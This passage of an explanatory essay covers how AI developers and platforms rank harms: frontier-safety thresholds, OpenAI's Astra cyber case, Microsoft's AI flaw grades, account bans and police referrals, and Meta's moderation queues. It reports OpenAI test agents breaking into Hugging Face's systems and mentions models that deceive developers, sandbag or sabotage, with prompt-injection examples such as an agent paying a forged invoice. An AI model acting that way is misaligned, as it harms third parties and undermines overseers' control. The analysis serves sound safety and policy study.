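None of Anthropic's four thresholds is about persuasion. Anthropic discusses manipulation as something a misaligned model might do, and suggests that developers look for evidence that their models don't tend to deceive or manipulate users. This could expose a model that lies to its own developers about a safety test, but it wouldn't detect a political party using an obedient model to mislead voters. Anthropic says the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its Usage Policy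 and its research on societal impacts address other concerns.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The threshold covers a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes situations. Research on persuasion probably didn't change enough in those months to explain the difference. More likely, the companies disagreed about what belongs on a list of severe dangers.

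Developers also face pressure from competitors, which no choice of list can remove. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy included a promise to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because if careful developers stopped and others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

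Under a related clause, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

Scammers can move to another chatbot, and the same problem arises here with much more at stake. A safeguard against biological weapons prevents little if an equally capable model is available without one. The companies are right to take that into account, but doing so weakens their promises. An outsider can check whether Anthropic has done what it planned, but will find it much harder to check whether a competitor's behaviour justified Anthropic doing less than it recommends for everyone.

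### When the law writes part of the list

Developers no longer have full control over which severe dangers they prepare for. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, lists four systemic risks: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophe with numerical thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives these as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident to which a model materially contributed, though the statute also counts serious injuries. OpenAI's own definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars, so its financial threshold is at least 200 times California's. If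 a model materially contributed to an attack on a hospital network that killed 100 patients, the attack would be a catastrophe under California law but would fall below OpenAI's threshold.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they could face fines if they break the commitments in their own frameworks, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California and the EU.

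OpenAI now keeps two lists of severe risks, one in its Preparedness Framework and one in the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to explain how it meets the legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Where the lists overlap, the second takes little extra work. For example, the top two of the Frontier Governance Framework's three tiers of cyber ability reuse much of the wording of the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds.

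Manipulation is on the legal list, 13 months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list. This has had limited effect so far. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks on the legal list, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It has set no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory".

The company's explanation is that monitoring after release may work better against manipulation than testing a model beforehand. That argument is convincing for influence operations, because the damage depends on whether a campaign finds an audience, which no test of the model can show. It is less convincing for a chatbot that manipulates a user in a private conversation, because the problem there is the model's own behaviour, and a developer could test for at least some of that before release.

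Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance, the Frontier Compliance Framework. In December 2025, Anthropic described it as covering cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It didn't name manipulation. Anthropic's voluntary policy, by contrast, has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

| Danger | OpenAI's own list | Anthropic's own list | OpenAI's legal list |
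|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | No separate threshold | Included, but no tiers of their own |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No separate threshold | Three tiers |
| AI speeding up AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Part of loss of control |
| Models acting against their developers | Research categories | Threshold | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
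| Persuasion and manipulation | Removed in 2025 | No separate threshold | Included, but no tiers |

The legal lists set a minimum range of dangers that companies must cover, but listing a danger doesn't give companies a way to measure it. OpenAI has the same difficulty measuring nuclear weapons risks under the law as it had under its own framework, because the information is still classified.

### What happened when a model reached a threshold

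In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, without waiting for proof that the model had reached the threshold.

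OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company was sure the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

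The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest training run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. When it formally rated the model Critical, it also announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

This is good evidence for choosing dangers in advance. OpenAI had picked cyberattacks and described the Critical level well before it had a model that could reach that level, so in August its staff didn't have to first argue about whether such an ability mattered. The case is weaker evidence that the threshold binds the company, because OpenAI's leaders decide both when a model has crossed it and when the safeguards are good enough.

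An incident that same summer also exposed a gap. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents, which did not include Astra, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The damage was nowhere near thousands of deaths, and it came from a test inside OpenAI, not from a customer using a released model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring hadn't covered every training run and internal use in which models had tools. OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would revise the framework.

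So the screen had identified the right danger, but OpenAI hadn't fully guarded against one of the ways it could happen. Minor incidents can reveal such gaps, so people who prepare for catastrophes have a reason to study harms far below their severity threshold.

Dangers can also become harder to measure as models improve, so a company that dropped dangers whenever they became hard to measure would drop some of them just as they became serious. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

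Listing a danger also doesn't guarantee that anyone will work on it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### What a screen protects and what it misses

The argument for a screen is that time is scarce and that a company can't correct some mistakes. Testing staff are under pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, though the company's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said automation had helped strike "a good balance". If the same few people also had to handle every complaint about rude or biased answers, they would probably put the complaints first, because complaints arrive daily and pandemics are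 rare.

Screening for severe dangers can exclude a harm that is expected to kill more people than one it includes. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone uses AI to start an outbreak that kills a million people, which gives an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that bad medical advice from chatbots kills 2,000 people a year, one at a time, in different hospitals. The outbreak easily meets OpenAI's criteria. The medical advice probably doesn't, because the harm builds up slowly and the company can correct the model. It doesn't meet California's definition either, since no single incident involves more than 50 people.

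A project that cut the outbreak risk by a tenth would save 100 lives a year on average, and one that cut the deaths from bad medical advice by a fifth would save 400. If the two projects needed the same staff, a team that ranked by marginal benefit would start with the medical advice. It would never make this comparison if it used only the screen.

The company could answer that it can learn from bad medical advice by studying the first hundred cases, fixing the model and checking whether deaths fall, whereas fixing the model after an outbreak has killed a million people would be too late. That is a strong reason to reserve some staff for irreversible dangers, even when other work comes out ahead in the calculations. It doesn't establish how many staff to reserve, and it depends on somebody actually studying the hundred cases.

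Leaving out slow harms to society is harder to justify, because they may also be irreversible by the time they are obvious. For example, OpenAI has no tracked category for the concentration of power, although the experts in the Delphi study took seriously the chance that it could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closer to covering this risk, but it covers sudden shifts in the balance of power better than gradual ones.

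The developers reply that other policies deal with whatever the screen leaves out. OpenAI says its safety work covers many harms that fall short of its definition of severe, and Anthropic has a separate framework for everyday harms alongside its Usage Policy. The reply has some merit, because the Preparedness Framework was never meant to be OpenAI's whole safety programme, and a harm the screen excludes may still get more staff than one it includes.

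OpenAI makes stronger commitments on tracked dangers than on persuasion. For a tracked danger, it commits to testing every major new model, having a group of senior staff review the results, publishing findings and holding back a model whose safeguards aren't good enough. For persuasion, it offers usage rules and investigations, which usually start after the misuse has begun. OpenAI has not publicly stated a level of persuasive ability at which it would delay a release.

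OpenAI would have done better to make persuasion a research category in 2025. That would have committed it to developing tests and reviewing the evidence periodically, without delaying any model's release. Research categories are for dangers that might contribute to severe harm, and a model that could talk an employee into giving up a password, or a laboratory into shipping a pathogen, would make the tracked dangers worse. OpenAI could object that persuasion belongs elsewhere, but it kept a research category for sandbagging, which also matters for its effect on other dangers, since it harms nobody by itself but can hide them.

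## How do AI developers rank everyday misuse and harm to users?

Most everyday harms from chatbots are far too small to reach a catastrophe threshold. Anthropic (2026) studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity separately from the catastrophic risks in its scaling policy, and any company with a popular chatbot also has to deal with scams, harassment and bad advice. Developers rank these harms with loose lists of factors or with fixed grades, and they set thresholds for acting against individual users.

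### Anthropic's harm framework

According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic’s New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today’s Models*, Anthropic sorts the harms its models could do into five dimensions: physical (bodily health), psychological (mental health and thinking), economic (money and property), societal (communities and institutions) and individual autonomy (people's freedom to make their own decisions). One case can involve several dimensions. For example, a romance scam can take a victim's savings and leave the victim depressed.

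Within each dimension, staff consider how likely the harm is, how many people it affects and which groups they belong to, how long it lasts, how directly the model caused it, how much the technology added, and how feasible it is to reduce. These factors cover most of what a team needs to estimate a project's marginal benefit. Likelihood and scale help estimate the number of cases, duration is part of severity, and feasibility bears on the share of the harm the project would avert. The main missing factor is how many staff the project would need.

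Staff use the framework to identify what matters about a harm, not to give it a score. This makes it easier to deal with harms that nobody had thought of when the company wrote the list. It also keeps staff aware of losses that can't be measured in money, such as the discrimination in the Dutch welfare scandal.

The drawback is that staff have to decide how much each factor counts. Suppose 10,000 users each get one insulting answer, and ten users each spend a year believing a delusion that the chatbot encouraged. Employees following the framework could put the insults first because of their scale or the delusions first because of their duration. A manager could also make the decision first and then pick whichever factor supported it, so it would help to write down which factor settled each case.

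Anthropic applied the framework to computer use, in which a model operates software on someone's behalf. It found additional risks in financial software and banking platforms, where unauthorised automation could lead to fraud, a mainly economic harm. A reviewer going through the factors might ask how many accounts one criminal could reach by using a model, how long victims would take to notice, and how much more the model could do than an ordinary script. Anthropic used the exercise to identify where it might need to add monitoring and enforcement without making the tool less useful.

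The framework helped Anthropic choose safeguards for one product, but the example doesn't show whether a team with few engineers should work on bank fraud or harassment first.

Anthropic also used the framework to study refusals, because a model trained to be harmless can withhold information that people need. Anthropic says it cut unnecessary refusals by 45% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it has since replaced, while keeping strong safeguards against harmful content. Counting unnecessary refusals as failures seems right, because a team that counted only harmful answers could improve its record by refusing more.

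Claude gets similar unscored guidance. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reprints a passage in which Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the benefits of helping against how severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects and how far Claude would be responsible. The list also includes Anthropic's own interests, such as its reputation. A company can reasonably care about its reputation, but outsiders can't tell from an unscored list how often reputation outweighs harm to a user.

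### Microsoft's severity grades

Software security teams often use grades instead. Microsoft extended this practice to AI in Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), and its security staff use the resulting table as a guide when they triage reported flaws. One of the main flaws it covers is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a text, such as an email, and the model follows them as if they came from a trusted source. These are some of the grades:

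| Flaw | Circumstances | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Attacker takes another user's data or acts on their behalf, and the victim does nothing | Critical |
| Prompt injection | Same result, but the victim has to click at least once | Important |
| Prompt injection | Attacker only influences the model's output | None (content issue) |
| Poisoned training data | Model makes decisions that affect other users | Critical |
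| Poisoned training data | Only the attacker sees the results | Low |
| Extracting another user's messages | Messages are confidential | Important |
| Copying a model | Model is confidential | Critical |
| Extracting a model's hidden instructions | Any | Not in scope |

Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, and it reserves the right to classify anything the table doesn't cover. In the version for its online services, Microsoft says it always prioritises fixing flaws rated Important or Critical.

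Fixed grades also contain value judgements, but outsiders can see them and object to specific ones. For example, copying a confidential model is graded Critical, while extracting another customer's confidential messages is graded Important. That order may partly reflect the model's value to its owner, although a thief could also run the copy without its safeguards.

### One report under a lens and a grade

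A customer might report that the shopping agent paid a forged invoice because of instructions hidden in it. A reviewer using Microsoft's table would check whether the attacker had made the agent act on the customer's behalf and whether the customer had to do anything. The flaw is Critical if the agent paid without asking, and Important if the customer clicked to approve the payment. The reviewer could finish in minutes, and a colleague would probably choose the same grade. But the amount stolen doesn't affect the grade, so a flaw that costs customers $20 each could be graded the same as one that empties their accounts.

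Using Anthropic's factors, the reviewer would ask how much money customers had lost, whether small firms lost the most, and whether the same invoice would have fooled a human bookkeeper. Collecting the answers might take a week, but the reviewer might learn from them that a spending limit would prevent most of the damage, which the grade would not show.

Suppose another report describes a chatbot that persuaded a user to stop taking heart medication. Microsoft's table has no grade for this case because nobody attacked the system or stole data. The company assesses problems with content separately. Anthropic's framework would count the case as physical harm and perhaps also as harm to autonomy. A team that worked only from Microsoft's table would fix the invoice flaw and never reach the medication report, which is more likely to involve a death.

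Grades therefore suit large numbers of similar flaws, while a lens is better for comparing unlike harms. Anthropic itself grades jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. It argues that developers and governments need consistent terms for how dangerous each jailbreak is. SecurityBrief UK reports that staff add up four scores, including how much skill an attack would take and how easily others could discover the technique. The total determines the grade, which ranges from informational to a critical level called CJS-4.

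That grade is a minimum. Staff can raise it if the scores understate the danger, for instance because the jailbreak helps find flaws in widely used software. This lets staff use their judgement where an error would be most serious. It could also push grades upwards over time, and if most jailbreaks ended up near the top, the scale would no longer help staff decide which to fix first.

### From a flagged conversation to a ban

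Developers also have to decide what to do about individual users. Anthropic can warn, suspend or ban them. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of those appealed. If the same share of all bans were mistaken, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 47,000 accounts. The true number could be much lower, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal.

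Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, to 11.4 million, according to Anthropic (2026). The total alone can't show whether misuse grew, detection improved or Anthropic lowered its threshold for banning.

It makes sense to require stronger evidence for a police report than for a ban, because an appeal can restore a user's access to a chatbot, while a mistaken police report is harder to undo. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews conversations about harming others and can ban accounts. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm then get a deeper investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI says it doesn't report most bans to anyone else, even bans for violence. If a teenager seems to be in acute distress, it may notify a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's, without sharing the conversation.

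Companies handle child sexual abuse material differently because the law requires them to report it. A reviewer has to recognise the material but doesn't have to predict what the user will do next. This helps explain why OpenAI's child-safety reports outnumber its police referrals over violence by roughly 300 to one, comparing quarterly averages.

These thresholds help only if someone is looking for the harm and can keep up with the work. At one stage OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

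### The police threshold in the Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account about eight months before the shooting but didn't tell the police. Its policy for doing so required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical article by the law firm Edelson. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes the test as a "credible or imminent plan". A credible plan for next year would meet only the second test. Reviewers probably applied the stricter first test, because O'Leary used "and" in OpenAI's letter to the Canadian government.

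About a dozen OpenAI employees debated the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account, and some wanted to contact the police. Canadian police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting them before it. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (DW). The province sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

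The timing is a good argument against requiring a threat to be imminent before referring a user. OpenAI closed the account eight months before the attack, so a strict test would have ruled out a referral even if the reviewers had known that the user would eventually kill people. Banning a dangerous user also leaves the company knowing less about them without putting anyone else in a position to help.

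There are also serious arguments against referring more users to the police. OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper, that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. O'Leary also stressed the privacy of the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. Someone who has violent thoughts and wants help may not tell a chatbot about them if the conversation could lead to a police visit.

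### How many false alarms would a lower threshold cause?

A hypothetical example shows how large the problem could be. A chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom will attempt a serious attack this year. With a high threshold, the company refers 20 of the 50 to the police, along with 500 people who would never have hurt anyone. With a lower threshold, it refers 40 of the 50 and 5,000 harmless people, though those 5,000 are only one in 100,000 users.

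Lowering the threshold would find 20 more attackers and add 4,500 mistaken referrals, or 225 for each extra attacker found. This ratio matters more to the company's decision than the average at the lower threshold, which is 125 mistaken referrals for each correct one, because the decision only affects the extra cases. If the police could stop one in ten of the attackers they heard about, the change would prevent two attacks, with 2,250 more mistaken referrals for each attack prevented.

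Many people would accept this to prevent a shooting that kills eight. They might reconsider if police visits often went badly, or if the extra reports kept officers from more urgent cases. The best threshold therefore depends partly on what the police do with a report, which the company doesn't control.

Requiring credible evidence but not imminence seems better than referring everyone who writes about violence. OpenAI has moved partly in that direction. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that the company had started working with experts on its criteria several months earlier, apparently before the shooting. In April, OpenAI still described its test as "imminent and credible" risk. But O'Leary also said OpenAI would now refer the attacker's account, so the company must be interpreting "imminent" loosely.

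OpenAI also promised to give the Canadian police a direct contact and to periodically review the thresholds its detection software uses. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

In October, OpenAI announced milder measures that it could use when it has weaker evidence. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. If OpenAI flagged a novelist by mistake, the novelist would lose an afternoon's work, which is much less harmful than a visit from the police.

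Other changes apply even when a user shows no sign of being dangerous. ChatGPT will no longer give teenagers practical information about weapons or security systems, and it will give all users less detail about past mass attacks. These limits work without identifying who is dangerous, but they make ChatGPT slightly less useful to everyone with a legitimate question, such as a historian studying how an attacker obtained a gun.

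OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. The number of referrals to police would be much more informative if the company also published what share of them the police considered credible, and how that share changed after the company loosened its referral criteria.

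## How do trust-and-safety teams decide what a reviewer sees next?

At the end of 2021, about 15,000 people reviewed more than two million posts, pictures and videos a day for Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram. They couldn't look at everything, so software set the order in which they saw items. Meta's engineers have published the formula it used, so readers can work out which harms it ranked highest.

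### From arrival order to ranking

Facebook's reviewers used to review users' reports in the order they arrived. This treats everyone who files a report equally, but it lets the people who report the most decide what reviewers look at. According to Meta, reviewers often spent too much time on posts that were mild or clearly within the rules, and too little on the most harmful ones.

Platformer's *The tier list* describes a May 2019 note from the Facebook Papers, the internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed to American authorities. According to the note, reviewers found no violation in 75% of hate speech reports. The company planned to make such reports harder to file and to close reports automatically if few people had seen the post or the problem wasn't severe. The note's author added that the company was overspending on outside reviewers and would have to cut capacity,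 so Facebook moved towards ranking partly to save money and partly to find worse violations.

*How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) announced a new order for reviewing posts. Software would rank them by virality (how fast they were spreading), severity and the likelihood that they broke the rules. It could automatically remove posts when a violation was almost certain, leaving doubtful cases to human reviewers.

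### The integrity value formula

Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, describe how Meta combined the three factors into one score, called integrity value:

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Meta assigns a severity number to each type of violation, and a post that breaks no rule has a severity of zero. Until a reviewer has looked at a post, the software can only predict its severity. The formula accounts for the likelihood of a violation through this prediction, which is lower for a post that is probably harmless.

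Only a post's future views count toward its score. If a million people have already seen a post and nobody will see it again, it gets a low score because removing it would prevent almost nothing. The software predicts future views from how similar posts by similar users have spread, using a model in which each burst of attention makes further attention more likely.

The constant moves severe posts with small audiences up the queue. Suppose a mild insult (severity 1) will get 100,000 more views, and a threat against a named person (severity 100) will get 50. Without a constant, the insult scores 100,000 and the threat only 5,000. Adding a constant of 2,000 to each post's expected views raises the insult's score to 102,000 and the threat's to 205,000, so a reviewer sees the threat first. Any constant above about 960 would put the threat ahead.

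Meta tuned the constant to give enough priority to severe posts that don't spread. Deciding how much priority is enough is a value judgement, though the constant looks like a technical setting. The constant also adds the same imaginary audience to every post, so the formula can't account for threats whose damage depends on whether one particular person reads them.

Integrity value is close to expected harm, with views as the number of instances, but it leaves out how long a review takes. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes another Facebook measure, review value, that can include this. If a long video takes ten minutes to review and a comment takes 30 seconds, a reviewer can check 20 comments in the time needed for one video, so the video has to do 20 times as much harm as a comment to justify the time. Review value is therefore closer to marginal benefit per unit of reviewer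 time.

### Why Meta dropped fixed quotas

Facebook at first used separate software for each type of violation, such as nudity or hate speech, and gave each type a fixed share of reviewers' time. Quotas guarantee that somebody looks at every type. But if hate speech doubles overnight, the hate speech reviewers fall behind while their colleagues work through mild cases of nudity. Violations do change that quickly, partly because the people who post them try to avoid detection.

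Meta then moved to a single model that ranked all types of violation together. It did better overall but was less precise on some types than the specialised models, and it was slow to pick up new ones. The system in the 2022 paper brought the specialised models back and let them compete for the same reviewers.

The system had to make scores from different models comparable. A score of 0.8 from a nudity model might usually mean a serious violation, while 0.8 from a hate speech model might usually mean a harmless joke. For each model, the system checked how severe reviewers had found posts with similar scores and rescaled the scores accordingly. It then gave each post the highest of its rescaled scores. It updated these calculations every five minutes and gave more weight to reviewers' recent decisions.

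After the 2021 European football championship final, users posted racist abuse at Black players with emojis that are harmless elsewhere. Retraining a large model would have taken too long, so engineers wrote a simple rule that looked for those emojis in discussions of football, and combined it with a check of the post's tone. The system could learn from reviewers' decisions how reliable the rule was, and give the rule less weight once the abuse had subsided. Under quotas, a manager would first have had to move reviewers from other work.

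### Reviewing some posts in order to learn

The system has no measure of a post's actual severity until a person reviews it. If it always selected the posts with the most certain predictions, a new rule might never get enough reviews to show that it is useful.

Engineers call this a bandit problem, after the gambler who must play several slot machines to learn which one pays best. Meta handled it by adding a margin for uncertainty to each prediction. Suppose an established model predicts a severity of 6 for one post with a margin of 1, and a new rule predicts 4 for another with a margin of 5. The totals are 7 and 9, so the new rule's post ranks higher. As reviewers judge more of the rule's posts, its margin shrinks. If the prediction is still 4 when the margin has fallen to 1, the total is 5 and the rule's posts rank lower.

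Some reviews go to posts that look less harmful than others in the queue. This gives teams a small, continuous way to study harms before ranking them, and it helps keep new harms, which have no record yet, from being overlooked. It can't help with a harm that none of the models flag.

### Ranking by how fast the harm grows

Posts may have to wait for review, so the system also has to determine which ones can wait. Suppose posts A and B are equally severe. A will get 72,000 more views over the next month, at a steady 100 an hour, while B will get 20,000 within the next hour and few after that. A reviewer can check one now and the other in an hour. A has the higher integrity value, but checking it first allows 20,000 views of B, whereas checking B first allows only 100 views of A.

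Meta ranked posts by how fast their integrity value was changing rather than by its total. The idea comes from research on queues, where, under certain conditions, it is best to serve first the job whose delay does the most harm per unit of time.

Makhijani and colleagues explain that Facebook didn't meet those conditions. The mathematics assumes a steady flow of work, enough staff to keep up and that the harm from waiting is known when a job arrives. At Facebook the flow changed constantly, staff couldn't always keep up and nobody knew how severe a post was until someone had reviewed it. Views also come in jumps, so engineers have to choose a period over which to measure the rate, and the theory doesn't specify how long that period should be.

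The shortage of staff matters most. In the example, delaying the slow post by an hour does little harm because a reviewer is free by then. If new, faster-spreading posts keep arriving, the reviewer may never get to the slow one, and it will collect all 72,000 views. A team that ranks by rate of change should watch for posts that stay in the queue for weeks.

Facebook built a simulator to test changes to its review queues before making them. In one example, moving a queue of posts to reviewers in Texas raised the share of reviewers' time in use from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average wait rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. A queue that looks efficient can be close to failing, because reviewers with no spare time can't absorb a sudden rush.

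### What the 2021 test measured

Meta compared the new system with the single ranking model between 9 and 20 August 2021. Reviewers handled 1,184,526 items under the old ranking and 963,908 under the new one. For the same review time, the new system raised total integrity value by 13%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the gain was probably real but could have been close to zero or nearly twice as large. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old model would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year to match the new system, or roughly 390 people working 2,000 hours each.

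Meta measured the gain using its own severity weights. If those weights rated harassment too low, a system that showed reviewers less harassment could still score as an improvement. The test is good evidence that the system served Meta's priorities better, but it doesn't show whether those priorities were right.

The researchers also removed the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets midway through the test because of "world events". The Taliban took Kabul during the test, and Dari and Pashto are Afghanistan's main languages. Removing these markets made the comparison cleaner, but the result can't show how well the system worked during a sudden crisis, which is when ranking matters most.

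### Which countries come first

A ranking formula can only rank posts that software or users have flagged, and in 2021 Facebook had much better software for some languages than for others. According to an internal study of a Hindu nationalist network in India, quoted in the Facebook Papers, Facebook lacked software for Hindi and Bengali, so "much of this content is never flagged or actioned". Unflagged posts never entered the review queue, so Facebook never calculated their integrity value.

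Platformer describes how Facebook sorted countries into tiers at the end of 2019 to plan for elections:

| Tier | Countries | Protection around elections |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" with continuous monitoring, and alerts to election officials |
| One | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar, with less enforcement and fewer alerts outside the election period |
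| Two | 22 others | No war rooms |
| Three | The rest of the world | Review only if a moderator escalated something |

Other documents showed that Facebook had no software for detecting misinformation in Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia, although it had put all three countries in its highest risk group in 2020. It also had none for detecting hate speech in Ethiopia, which was in a civil war.

Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, replied that dividing resources this way followed the United Nations' guiding principles for business, which ask companies to consider the scale and severity of a harm and whether they can remedy it. She also said Facebook had native speakers reviewing posts in more than 70 languages, while the UN has six official languages.

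In *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk*, Sissons and Isaac give the company's account of its method. Every six months, staff ranked countries by three things: long-term conditions such as social tension and past violence, how central Facebook's apps were to life there, and current events such as elections or atrocities. By October 2021, the company reported having hate speech detection in seven languages, including Hindi, Bengali, and the Ethiopian languages Amharic and Oromo.

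Sissons has a good case for ranking countries, since a company can't build everything everywhere at once. The factors she and Isaac list are also sensible. But Platformer found that the company applied the criteria without making them public or opening them to outside review, so outsiders couldn't check why, for example, Italy was in a higher tier than Ethiopia.

These decisions are hard to correct because they take a long time to carry out. According to one internal note, building hate speech software and improving enforcement usually took a year after a country became a priority. The note recommended building software for countries with continuing violence and using faster tools for short outbreaks. This approach is reasonable, but it requires someone to predict which outbreaks will be short.

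One of the faster tools is showing a suspect post to fewer people while staff investigate. A company might reduce reach more for a post with a 50% chance of being hate speech than for one with a 25% chance. Like OpenAI's plan to pause accounts when evidence is weak, this does less damage when the software is wrong, and it takes effect before a reviewer is free.

### Meta's 2025 turn towards severe violations

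According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta decided in January 2025 that its software would keep searching for illegal content and severe violations, but that it would rely more on user reports to find milder ones. This was a partial return to the report-driven system Meta had criticised. But users can't report what they don't see, and if all the members of a private group enjoy bullying a classmate, none of them is likely to complain. Meta did keep hiding bullying from teenagers without waiting for reports.

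The company said it did this because it was making too many mistakes. In December 2024 it removed millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been wrong. It switched off automated systems that made mistakes too often and began to require more confidence before removing a post.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence.

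Meta halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the total reduction at more than 75%. Meta first published its worldwide precision (the share of removals that were correct) in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram in the middle of 2026.

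Precision is only half of what a team needs to know, because a company can raise it by removing nothing except the most obvious violations. The posts it missed show up in prevalence, which Meta measures as a share of views, using samples that reviewers label. Prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose much more:

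| Quarter | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) supplied the figures for the second half of 2025. Prevalence tripled in 18 months, but the first and last figures aren't strictly comparable because of the change in labelling. Meta blamed its effort to reduce mistakes for a rise in the second quarter of 2025, which it didn't quantify. It said it had since taken steps to limit the increase. So the new policy did let more violent content through, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the tripling it caused.

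The figures don't support the critics' worst case, but they can't fully rule it out. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta had also rewritten its hate speech rules to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. Those posts no longer count as violations, so they don't add to the measured prevalence of hate speech, however many people see them.

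### When software replaces the reviewer

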